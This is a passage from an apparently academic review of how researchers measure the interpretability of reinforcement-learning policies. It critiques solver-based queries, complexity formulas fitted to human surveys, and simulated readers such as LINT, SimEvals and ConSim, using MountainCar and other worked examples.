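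The study left out trees because verifying them requires different software, so the verification times would not be comparable. If a tree took one second and a network took ten, the difference could come from the policies, the algorithms or the effort programmers put into each solver. Researchers could translate both policies into the same kind of formula and give both formulas to one solver, much as unfolding puts policies into one programming language. But a general solver may handle formulas from one kind of policy better than those from another, so researchers would need to check the ranking with several solvers.

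### From a fast answer to human understanding

The argument that easy queries make a policy understandable has four steps:

1. To understand a policy, a person must be able to answer certain questions about it.
2. The formal queries capture those questions.
3. If a query is easy for a class, a computer can answer it quickly for the policies people actually use.
4. If a computer can answer a query quickly, a person can work out or grasp the answer.

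The first step is reasonable, and the queries cover some of the questions people ask. The minimum change query is close to the counterfactual questions that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend for experiments. But none of the queries covers whether the car in MountainCar will reach the flag, which depends on the hill as well as the policy. The third step often holds, though the ensembles show that a query can be in P and still take far too long to answer.

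The weakest part of this approach is the assumption that what is hard for computers is also hard for people. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* calls the effect of computational complexity on human decisions "basically an open empirical question", though it reviews evidence that complexity does affect them. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* reports an experiment in which each participant solved 64 or 72 examples of one of three NP-complete problems: a logic puzzle, finding a short route between cities, or choosing valuable items within a limit. Performance depended on measures of an example's hardness in similar ways across the three problems.

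This is some evidence that people and computers find the same things hard. But all three problems are in the same complexity class, so the class cannot explain why people did better on some examples than on others. The experiment therefore supports measuring the difficulty of an individual policy rather than ranking whole classes. The participants were also solving puzzles instead of reading models.

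The experiment by Slack and colleagues is more relevant to the question, but its results fit the ranking poorly. Computing an output and recomputing it after a stated change to one input are both in P for trees, linear models and networks, yet people did much better with trees.

A computer's running time can also understate how long a question would take a person to answer by hand. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Pong has 385 leaves. To find how far the inputs can move before the action changes, a person might have to check about ten tests for each leaf. At two seconds per test, that would take more than two hours, compared with 2.9 seconds for the computer.

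Even a correct answer may not give much understanding. Audemard and colleagues found one image of a handwritten digit for which a decision tree had 482,185,073,664 different sufficient reasons, counting only those with no unnecessary inputs. Two of the reasons they show involve very different pixels. A computer can find one such reason quickly, but someone who sees only that one could easily misunderstand what the tree relies on. Questions about which changes to the input would alter the tree's output have a more manageable number of answers. For trees that distinguish 4s from 9s, one image had more than 700 trillion sufficient reasons, while no image they sampled had more than 106 minimal sets of changes.

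### Answering people's questions with tools

Defenders of the approach can reply that if queries about a policy are easy for a computer to answer, people can use a tool instead of working out the answers by hand.

Bastani and colleagues trained a 31-node tree to play a simplified version of Pong, and it got a perfect score in testing. But a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers examined this case by hand, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree to correct it. They then ran the solver again and proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

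Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, developed a more general language in which users can write their own queries about yes-or-no models. Answering any fixed query takes only a fixed number of calls to a solver, provided that a computer can quickly check whether the model gives every completion of a partial input the same output. This check is quick for decision trees but not for neural networks in general.

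A query language needs limits because some queries are extremely hard to answer, even for decision trees. An earlier language, FOIL, allowed such queries, yet it could not express minimum sufficient reason. Only some questions about a decision tree are therefore easy to answer.

The reply is a convincing reason to prefer policies that tools can analyse. But it changes what researchers measure, from how well a person understands the written policy to how well a person and a solver work together. The person still has to choose a useful question, express it formally and interpret the result, and researchers have to test separately whether people can judge formal specifications. Solver time measures none of this, and it falls whenever someone writes a faster solver, even though the policy is no easier to read.

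## Formulas fitted to people's answers

Researchers can test people once, fit a formula that predicts their answers from countable features of what they read, and then use the formula to score new models without more participants. This works only if the new models resemble the ones in the study.

### Weights chosen by hand

Before anyone fitted such a formula, researchers chose the weights themselves. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* measures the complexity of a policy by adding up a weight for each of its parts:

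| Part of the policy | Weight |
|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 |
| Addition, subtraction or multiplication | 1 |
| Division | 2 |
| "And" or "or" | 4 |
| Absolute value, or tanh (an S-shaped function) | 4 |
| "If" | 5 |

The weights come from Eureqa, a commercial program that searches for formulas. The researchers suggested that the experts who receive a policy could set their own weights, but they did not test any weights on readers. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) describes this approach as one in which researchers first claim that a class of models is interpretable, then develop algorithms to optimize within it.

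With these weights, one line of policy B (0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575) has a complexity of 9, from three constants, two variables and four operations. Policy A has a complexity of at least 9, with 5 for the "if" and 1 each for the velocity, the zero and the two actions. The comparison has no listed weight, and including it could only raise the total. People very likely find policy A easier to read than that single line of B, even though A's complexity is at least as high.

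Lage and colleagues found no significant difference between "and" and "or" in pilot studies for their experiments with if-then rules, which is a little evidence for giving the two the same weight. But it is odd for "and" to have four times the weight of a multiplication, since most people working by hand would rather check two conditions than multiply by 30.830.

### A survey about algebra

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues fitted the weights to answers from an online survey. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, a few constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight four-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

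Four questions tested simulatability by having people estimate a formula's output or pick its graph. In one, people had to estimate (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is about −41.

The other four questions asked how the output behaves as one variable changes. For example, 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) is bounded when x is between −1 and 1, but it is undefined for positive x in that range because the sine is negative there. The researchers used these questions to measure decomposability, but the questions are closer to asking what happens when an input changes than to Lipton's requirement that every part have its own intuitive explanation.

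In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers. The researchers then grouped the answers by four features of the formula:

- its size, meaning the number of variables, constants and operations
- the number of operations
- the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots
- the number of consecutive compositions of these, as when a sine contains a square root

For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If people were right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 0.6, the group scored 45%. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

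- score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions

They checked the fit by predicting each data point from the others. On these left-out points, R², the share of the variation that a model explains, was about 0.55, and the average error was 26%. That is a decent result for four simple counts. But the paper doesn't report how well size alone predicts the same points, so it is unclear how much the other three features help.

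Including confidence in the target makes the score harder to use. A formula that people get right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.4 scores 36%, as does one they get right 40% of the time with a confidence of 0.9. Someone relying on people to check a policy would much prefer the first. The researchers also combined both kinds of question, so the fitted formula cannot show whether a model is easy to compute but hard to predict when an input changes.

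The same line of policy B has a size of 9 and four operations, all arithmetic, so it scores 79.1 − 1.8 − 2.0 = 75.3. The shorter formula cos(sin(velocity)) has a size of 3, with two non-arithmetic operations and one composition. It scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2, about as low as a weighted sum of seven inputs. This ranking seems right for someone working by hand, but the short formula would be quicker to compute with a scientific calculator.

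In formulas that use only arithmetic, each extra operation adds one variable or constant, so it lowers the score by 0.9 points. The fitted formula therefore ranks these formulas exactly as ranking by size would. It improves on size only when some of the formulas contain functions such as sines.

### The formula as a search objective

Virgolin and colleagues then used their formula to search for new models, which were also formulas, on 13 prediction problems. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best models found so far. One version minimized error and maximized the fitted score, while the other minimized error and model size. Each run produced a range of models, from the most accurate to the simplest.

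Near the accurate end of the range, the version using the fitted score had significantly lower error on new data in 9 of the 13 problems. Its formulas were often longer but usually contained fewer non-arithmetic operations. The researchers examined some of the formulas and judged them at least as interpretable as those from the other version, but did not test them on readers. They attributed the gain in accuracy to the score's four features, which let a wider variety of formulas survive the search than size alone does.

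The comparison also favors the fitted score, because it matches formulas by their position in each range and not by how interpretable they are. In a problem about the noise made by an aircraft wing section, the typical formula near the accurate end had 13 symbols with the fitted score and 5 with size. The longer formula also had a worse fitted score. The same was true in at least two other problems, so some of the accuracy came from allowing formulas that were more complex by both measures.

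### Estimators for one reader

A formula fitted to everyone's answers ignores differences between readers. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) introduced ML-PIE, a system that trains a small neural network for each user while it searches for formulas. The system shows the user two formulas at a time, and the user clicks on the more interpretable one. The network learns from these choices to estimate the interpretability of every other formula in the search. To save the user's time, the system asks about the formulas whose estimates are least certain.

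The network uses the four features from the survey, plus the number of constants and the number of different variables. It first learns to imitate the 2020 formula on 100 random examples, so that its early estimates are not arbitrary.

The researchers tried ML-PIE with 61 engineering students on two problems, predicting house prices in Boston and credit approval in Germany. Each run took about ten minutes. They used every student's estimator to rank about 9,000 formulas and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for random orders. The average distance was about 0.13 between two students' rankings, 0.20 between a student's ranking and the 2020 formula's, and 0.25 between a student's ranking and a ranking by size. Some pairs of students disagreed much more than the average pair.

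This suggests that most of the students had similar ideas of what is readable, and that the 2020 formula matches those ideas slightly better than size does. But every estimator began by imitating that formula, which could explain some of its advantage. The page also showed each formula's size, which may have influenced the students' choices.

At the end of each run, students compared formulas from their own search with similarly accurate ones from searches that used the 2020 formula or size, without knowing which was which. They had little preference between searches when the formulas were simple. For more complex formulas, they preferred their own results to those of the 2020 formula by almost 15% for house prices and 10% for credit. They also preferred their own results to those of the size search by 20% for house prices, but for credit they preferred the size results by about 7%.

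The researchers describe the overall preference as marginal. The students also gave only their opinions of the formulas and did not have to compute anything with them. The inputs had labels such as x₁₂, and the students did not know what these labels stood for, so they could judge a formula only by its shape. An estimator trained on such choices cannot learn that an engineer finds velocity easier to think about than an unfamiliar quantity.

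### Searching with people in the loop

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, had already included people in the search, but measured their performance instead of their preferences. They trained 500 decision trees on each dataset and kept those that were accurate enough. People then used one tree at a time to predict its output for a few inputs, and trees with shorter average times counted as better.

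After each tree, a statistical model estimated the response times for all the untested trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times. It also estimated how uncertain each prediction was. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of:

- predicted time − uncertainty

This rule favours trees that are probably quick to use and trees that little is known about. After ten rounds, people had tested only a small fraction of the 500 trees.

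The participants were machine learning researchers, and their response times fell over the ten rounds. Practice explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search did not use any computed measure of interpretability, so it was possible to check afterwards which measures matched the trees it found. The final tree had the fewest nodes and shortest paths on a dataset about whether mushrooms are edible, and the fewest features on census data about income.

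If different features matter for different datasets, one set of fitted weights cannot be right for all of them. However, each result comes from a single run of the search, and another run might have produced a different result. A simulation in the same paper separately supports involving people. The researchers treated one computed measure as the truth and ranked trees by another, and the tree that was best by the first measure could rank far down by the second. Using the correct measure on a few inputs often worked better than using a wrong one on 1,000. A small study of the right readers may therefore be more useful than an exact calculation of the wrong quantity.

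The choice of participants mattered too. In a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, response times varied so much that the search was not worth the cost. The method therefore works better for a project with a few committed readers than as a general measure for comparing published policies.

### From algebra to decision trees

Custode and Iacca (2020), in *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, applied the fitted formula to policies. They reversed its signs so that higher numbers mean harder policies, and changed the constant so that a policy that always takes the same action scores 0:

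- complexity = 0.2 × size + 0.5 × operations + 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations + 4.5 × consecutive compositions − 0.2

They kept the survey's weights, although none of the survey formulas contained an "if" or a comparison. Their published figures imply that they counted both as non-arithmetic operations, like sines, and counted an "if" with a comparison inside it as two compositions. A test of one input then always carries a penalty of 17.8, of which 15.8 comes from weights fitted to the difficulty people had with functions such as sines and square roots.

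For ordinary trees, the complexity is therefore 17.8 times the number of tests. Custode and Iacca's best ordinary tree for MountainCar has six tests, which gives 106.8. Counting nodes or leaves would rank such trees in the same order, so the survey adds nothing to a comparison between them.

It does make a difference when the policies have different forms. The table applies the same rules to policies from earlier sections, using the compact version of B, which has all three formulas inside "take the largest".

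| Policy | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Policy A | 17.8 |
| Policy B, compact version | 15.3 |
| B as an oblique tree | 61.5 |
| Staircase of 15 ordinary tests | 267.0 |

Policy B, with nine coefficients, is rated slightly easier than policy A, which has a single test. If "take the largest" counted as a composition on its own, B would score 19.8, still close to A. This is strong evidence against using the weights to compare trees with formulas.

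The formula also makes oblique tests look too easy, because each extra input in a weighted sum adds only 1.8 to the complexity score. One of Custode and Iacca's ordinary trees for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, compares the pole's angular velocity with 0.074 and its angle with 0.022, and scores 35.6. One of their oblique trees has a single test on a weighted sum of all four inputs and scores 24.1. Using the rough pencil-and-paper times from earlier, a person would need at most 4 seconds for the first tree and 112 for the second.

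There are other reasons to doubt that the weights carry over. The fitted formula counts every branch of a tree, so at best it measures the difficulty of the whole tree, not of a single decision. It also gives every constant the same weight, whether it is 0 or −30.830. The constants in the survey were 3.14, 6.28 and whole numbers up to 10, so the survey provides no evidence about thresholds like −30.830.

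The meaning of the inputs is missing as well. Hein, Limmer and Runkler print two policies for balancing a pole on a cart, one for a simulation and one for a physical machine:

- push = 6.98 × angle + 2 × angular velocity + position + 0.94 × cart velocity
- push = 25 × angle − (angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + angular velocity 8 steps ago) + position 7 steps ago + cart velocity 1 step ago

Both have 13 symbols and six arithmetic operations, so both score 73.5 on the original scale. But the second mixes readings from five different times, and its output changes sharply when the earlier angular velocity is near −0.65. Anyone who understands the task would probably find the first much easier to explain.

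Custode and Iacca also calculated the complexity of neural networks, with results as high as 984,160 for MountainCar. That network would score about −984,081 on the original scale, which was supposed to run from 0 to 100. A straight line fitted to short formulas is of little use for scoring models of that size, although the network is clearly harder to read than a six-test tree.

Virgolin and colleagues suggested extending their approach to decision trees. *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Custode, 2023) still gives the original weights from the algebra survey. Refitting them would require new answers from people reading policies, and those policies could not all be ordinary trees. Each extra test in an ordinary tree adds five to its size and two to each of the other counts, so the four features always rise together and their weights could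 not be separated with any amount of data. The study would have to include oblique tests and formulas, and add path length as a separate feature.

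## Language models and other simulated readers

A simulated reader is a model that replaces a human participant in a test of understanding. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including code, so they might respond to names and comments much as people do. A fitted formula, by contrast, does not account for what a policy's inputs mean.

### How the LINT score works

Bashir and colleagues built a score of this kind for programmatic policies and called it LINT, short for "LLM-based interpretability" (an LLM is a large language model). The idea is that a program is interpretable if one reader can describe it in ordinary language well enough for another to rebuild it. Separate instances of GPT-4 play three roles:

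1. The explainer gets the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in ordinary language. Its instructions ask for a high-level explanation without jargon. They rule out going through the code line by line but allow numbers.
2. The verifier checks the explanation for jargon and for keywords from the programming language. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new explanation.
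3. The reconstructor gets the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes five programs that should behave as described.

The researchers then compare each of the five reconstructions with the original and keep the best match. Without the restrictions on the explanation, the explainer could repeat the program word for word. It could even list the weights of a neural network, and the reconstructor would copy out a policy that nobody understands.

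The score for a set of *n* programs is the average match:

- LINT = (1/*n*) × Σ B(π, R(E(π)))

Here π is a program, E(π) is its explanation, R(E(π)) is the best program rebuilt from that explanation, and B measures how similarly two programs behave.

The policies in the main experiment play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources, construct buildings, train units and fight. Each policy played ten opponents, and the researchers measured the match in three ways:

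- **action match:** the share of states from the original policy's games in which both programs choose the same action
- **outcome match:** the share of opponents against which both programs get the same result (a win, draw or loss)
- **feature difference:** how far the programs differ in the resources they collect and the numbers of six types of unit and building they produce, where 0 is a perfect match

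Each measure has a weakness. Much of the game consists of workers collecting resources, so two quite different strategies can have a high action match. The outcome match means little if almost any policy would beat the opponents, or if almost any would lose to them. The feature difference does not measure what the units do after they are created.

A program wrote 20 of the policies in a small language made for the game, and people wrote another 10 in Java. The less interpretable versions are padded with useless lines. The computer-written policies have 10 of these lines at level 1 and 23 at level 2, while the human-written policies have 38 and 71.

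| Policies | Measure | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-written | Action match | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Computer-written | Outcome match | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Computer-written | Feature difference | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 |
| Human-written | Action match | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Outcome match | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Human-written | Feature difference | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

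Every measure got worse at each level. As a baseline, the researchers compared each computer-written policy with a different one chosen at random from the same 20. Those pairs had an average action match of 0.733 and a feature difference of 0.418. The programs rebuilt from the level 2 versions had an action match of 0.732, and by both measures they were no closer to the originals than a random substitute. On a scale where 0 is a random substitute and 1 is a perfect match, the action scores for the three versions are about 0.79, 0.50 and 0.

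Without giving GPT-4 any explanation, the researchers also asked it to write a program that plays well, and again kept the best of five. These programs matched the originals worst, so the explanations carried information about the policies.

### Problems with the obfuscation test

No people took part in this validation. It shows only that LINT separates versions that the researchers deliberately made different. A line count would order those versions perfectly, and LINT did slightly worse. For the human-written policies, the margins of error for levels 1 and 2 overlap on both the outcome match and the feature difference.

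The result of a second experiment is harder to explain by program length. The experiment compared ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, with ten programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the ordinary programs and none of the unreadable ones. Ranking the programs by line count would get at least one pair wrong, because the ordinary program for listing subsets is longer than the unreadable one.

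But these are extreme cases, and the ordinary programs solve textbook problems. Once an explanation makes clear that a program sorts a list, the reconstructor can write a sorting program from memory. The researchers compared only the programs' outputs, so a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation conveyed how the original program worked.

Something similar may have happened with the game policies. In the published example, the original policy trains workers upwards, heavy fighters towards the enemy and light fighters to the left. The explanation mentions none of these directions, yet the rebuilt program includes all three. The reconstructor may have guessed them or copied them from an example in its description of the language. Either way, the match is partly due to something other than the explanation.

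Keeping the best of five attempts also hides differences in difficulty. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a 30% chance of success on one attempt becomes an 83% chance of at least one success in five, and a 70% chance becomes 99.8%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 17.

Scores for different programming languages are also hard to compare. Adding 71 lines to the Java policies lowered their scores less than adding 23 lines did for the others. The Java policies may have been longer to begin with, or GPT-4 may have been better at Java than at a small language made for one game. Bashir and colleagues warn that LINT can underrate the interpretability of programs that require knowledge the model lacks. It can also overrate how interpretable programs are to beginners, who may lack the model's knowledge of strategy games. They regard user studies as the gold standard and advise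 against using LINT as a training target.

A better test would keep the length fixed. For example, researchers could replace meaningful names with random ones, or rank the 20 original policies by LINT and check whether people find the low-scoring ones harder. The second test would be more informative because it resembles how researchers would use the score.

### The effect of a stronger reader

These experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and language models have become far better at reading code since then. A current model would probably notice more often that the added lines do nothing and leave them out of its explanation. All three versions of a policy would then score close to 1, although people would still find the longest version just as tedious. LINT would no longer distinguish between programs, and scores from different years would not be comparable.

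A stronger model could also lower some scores, because it might stick more closely to the instruction to stay at a high level and so omit details that the reconstructor needs. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of LINT with a newer model, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Policy B's score could depend heavily on how strictly the explainer reads one instruction. Numbers are allowed, so an explainer could describe B in three sentences, one for each formula, and include all nine coefficients. The reconstructor would copy them, and B would get a perfect score, like policy A. A stricter explainer might count this as going line by line, and write instead that the car mostly pushes the way it is moving but turns round early on the slopes. That explanation is better for a person, but B would score lower because the reconstructor could not recover the coefficients from it.

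Limiting explanations to, say, 100 words would make the test harder for strong models. It would also make the score depend on how far the policy can be compressed. Allowing one attempt instead of five would be simpler.

*Scheduling That Speaks* suggests a check that takes fewer resources for explanations of factory-scheduling policies. It tests whether the explanation mentions only concepts that appear in the program and matches the program on whether each quantity makes a choice more or less likely. This would catch false explanations but not incomplete ones. For example, "The policy favours this rule when many operations are available" could pass, although nobody could work out an action from it.

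### Trained readers

Models other than language models can also serve as simulated readers. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of explanation they tested, a method they call SimEvals. The researcher first collects examples of what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, along with the correct answer to the study's question. The researcher then trains a model to predict that answer and tests it on new examples. The model's accuracy indicates how much useful information the explanation contains.

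The researchers tried this on three questions about prediction models: what the model will output, whether the output will rise if one input rises, and whether the model learned from faulty data. For the first, they used results from an earlier experiment with people. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 participants, 20 per condition, who practised on 15 examples and then answered 15 more.

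The table compares people with the trained models. For the first two questions, the models learned from 16 examples. For the third, each example contained 1,000 data points, which people saw as scatter plots. LIME and SHAP score how much each input contributed to an output, and Anchors gives conditions that are usually enough to determine the output. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each input.

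| Question | Information shown | Trained model correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| What is the output? | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| What is the output? | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Would the output rise? | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Would the output rise? | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
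| Would the output rise? | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Was the data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Was the data faulty? | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Was the data faulty? | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Was the data faulty? | Outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Apart from one tie, the trained models ranked the conditions in the same order as people for every question. This is some of the best evidence for any simulated reader, but only the large gaps between conditions deserve much trust. With 1,000 training examples instead of 16, the order of the bottom three conditions for the second question reverses. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences or treating a trained model's accuracy as an estimate of human accuracy.

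SimEvals are less suitable for written policies because they measure whether the information needed to work out the action is present. A complete policy always contains that information, whether it has one test or 1,400 weights, so a good enough trained reader would predict the actions of every policy correctly. A researcher can use SimEvals to identify explanations that are useless to everyone, but a researcher comparing two complete policies needs to know which one people can use.

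### Models of how people learn from examples

People can also learn about a policy by watching the agent. A policy summary is a small set of states with the agent's action in each, chosen so that someone who sees them can predict the agent's actions in other states. To choose the set automatically, a researcher needs a computational user model, which is a guess at how people generalize from examples.

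*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compared two simulated readers. The imitation reader predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The goal-inferring reader infers which rewards would explain the agent's actions, then plans how to obtain them. For each reader, an algorithm searched for the examples from which that reader could best reconstruct the policy.

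The two readers needed different examples. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the imitation reader predicted 67% of the test actions from a summary designed for it and 33% from one designed for the other reader. For the goal-inferring reader, the figures were 78% and 33%. The gaps were larger on a grid of coloured tiles.

The researchers then showed the summaries to 147 people and asked each to predict nine actions. For the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, and only one described inferring a goal. As the simulation would suggest, people did better with the imitation summary, getting 45% correct compared with 33%, when guessing would get 25%.

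On the grid, the type of summary made no difference: people were right 38% of the time with one type and 37% with the other. The 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% of the actions right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27%. Most participants' descriptions were too vague to classify. Some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though they had been told that only the colours mattered.

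A simulated reader therefore predicted the effect of a summary only when most people reasoned as it did. With a suitable summary, both simulated readers were also much more accurate than people. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) goes further and picks examples to correct what a particular user currently believes about the agent's rewards.

In MountainCar, for example, policy B stops pushing on the final climb. A reader who sees a few of its actions and infers that the goal is to reach the flag quickly might wrongly predict that it always pushes hard there. A reader who copies the nearest example would correctly predict that it stops, provided that the summary includes a state where it does.

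### Language models that predict outputs

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as readers of explanations for text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations describe concepts the classifier has learned. For example, the words "dentistry" and "teeth" might represent a concept that counts towards the answer "dentist".

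The test has three phases. The reader first gets a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the classifier. It then sees examples of the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation for each. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanations, since these could give away the answers. The score is:

- accuracy = number of outputs predicted correctly / number of new texts

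This resembles forward simulation with people but is much cheaper. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation and other settings, and the language model cost about $7 in total. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 also ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order. This agreement doesn't show that people would rank the methods the same way, and Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that they would.

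When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. The researchers suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then helped.

A September 2026 replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues), found serious faults in both versions of the test. It used four newer but fairly small language models as simulated readers, added more datasets, and tested two other kinds of explanation. It reproduced the original study's broad ranking of methods. But with real class names, explanations helped three of the four models only a little, and the fourth showed a different pattern.

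Given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, one reader correctly predicted the classifier's output for more than 70% of the test texts on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so a reader that always gave the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, a reader must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Apparently, the same texts were difficult for both the reader and the classifier.

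The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. For one group of medical professions, one method represented "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". The average score was 0.712 with both. Telling the reader to imitate the classifier generally made the reader's predictions worse.

To test the version with hidden names, the researchers wrote a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by saying that Class_0 goes with the concept "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. It tells the reader which label to use, and the reader can then classify the texts itself.

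Poché and colleagues note that their results do not prove that readers ignore explanations. Their simulated readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering, so larger models might behave differently. Explanations also helped more on a difficult dataset about emotions. Still, a metric is not safe to use without further checks if an empty explanation can get the best score.

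### Shortcuts when the output is an action

A reader could use the same shortcuts when predicting an agent's action, and prior knowledge may be an even bigger problem. MountainCar appears in many tutorials, so a language model probably knows that the car should accelerate in the direction it is already moving. The model could then predict policy A's actions perfectly without reading the policy. It would also do well on policy B if the test used states near the valley floor.

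The replication recommends including more cases that the classifier gets wrong. The equivalent for a policy is choosing states where it departs from the obvious action. B departs from the obvious rule in three of the five states used to compare A and B at the start, so a reader that ignored B's formulas would get those three wrong.

A more direct check is to change the policy. If an experimenter reverses policy A so that it pushes against the car's motion, a reader that follows the text should reverse all its predictions, while one that relies on prior knowledge of MountainCar will not. Researchers could do the same for any policy by swapping two actions or changing a threshold, then counting how many of the predictions that should change actually do.

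Hiding the names of the actions would be a poor way to stop the reader from solving the task from memory. If the actions were renamed "action 0", "action 1" and "action 2", a comment such as "push left to gain speed" next to "action 0" would reveal what that action does, and the reader could then do so. A heavily commented policy would outscore a clear one without comments, even if the comments were vague. An empty explanation that lists only the meanings of the actions would expose this problem, as it did for the text classifiers.

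A reader could also do well in MicroRTS by always predicting that workers collect resources, because that action is frequent. In a test based on SimEvals, the trained reader could learn one policy's behaviour from the labelled examples without using the policy's text. Chen and colleagues avoided this for two of their three questions by using a different underlying model in each example. A test for policies would similarly have to train the reader on many policies and evaluate it on new ones.

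Many current language models can run code, so they could predict the actions of any policy, including a large neural network, by executing it. Experimenters therefore have to disable such tools. Even then, a model that can write out long calculations may complete ones that a person would give up on.

### People and language models on the same test

Two studies from 2026 gave people and language models the same questions. Neither involved a policy, and their results differ a lot.

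In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked readers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to general-knowledge questions. Readers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The study used 50 original questions with seven modifications each, and 28 people took part.

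The language model gave the same prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Two readers flipping coins would agree about half the time. Two fairly good readers, one right 63% of the time and the other 80%, would agree on only about 58% of the questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

Explanations also raised accuracy more for language models than for people. People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the wider experiment, a weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. The models could apparently decline to guess, which may account for part of their gains, and they answered a larger set of questions. Even so, anyone relying on the models' results would probably have overestimated how much the explanations help people. The stronger model gained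 less because it already predicted many answers correctly without explanations, a ceiling effect that also threatens LINT.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found much better agreement on a different task. Some language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The researchers described when each expert is active. Two people and a language model then judged whether passages fitted these descriptions, labelling 150 passages for 25 experts.

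| Readers compared | Same answer | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80.7% | 0.487 |
| A person and the language model | 85.7% | 0.602 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The figures for two people imply chance agreement of about 62%, so 80.7% is less impressive than it looks. The language model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and the difference between the two rows was not statistically significant.

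Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. Judging whether a passage fits a description mostly requires understanding language, which these models do well. Predicting another model's answer requires a theory of how that model behaves, and people and language models may have different theories. Working out a policy's action differs from both because it involves following rules and doing arithmetic, and people make slips and lose their place in long calculations. Neither study shows that language models have difficulty with the same policies as people do.

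A validation study should compare how hard each policy is for a language model and for people, because agreement on individual answers is not quite enough to validate a measure of interpretability. Suppose a model predicts the actions of three policies with 99%, 95% and 90% accuracy, and people manage 90%, 70% and 55%. The model's answers would often differ from people's, but its accuracy would rank the policies in the same order as people's accuracy does. Another model might get 99% on all three and agree with people more often on the easy policy, but its scores would not rank the policies.

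### When a simulated reader is worth using

The strongest argument for simulated readers is that they can take meaning into account. A language model might do worse, as a person would, if the inputs had meaningless names, the comments were missing or one of them was misleading. Researchers could also ask it to find a planted fault or explain why the car must sometimes drive away from the flag. Counting symbols cannot assess how well a reader does either task.

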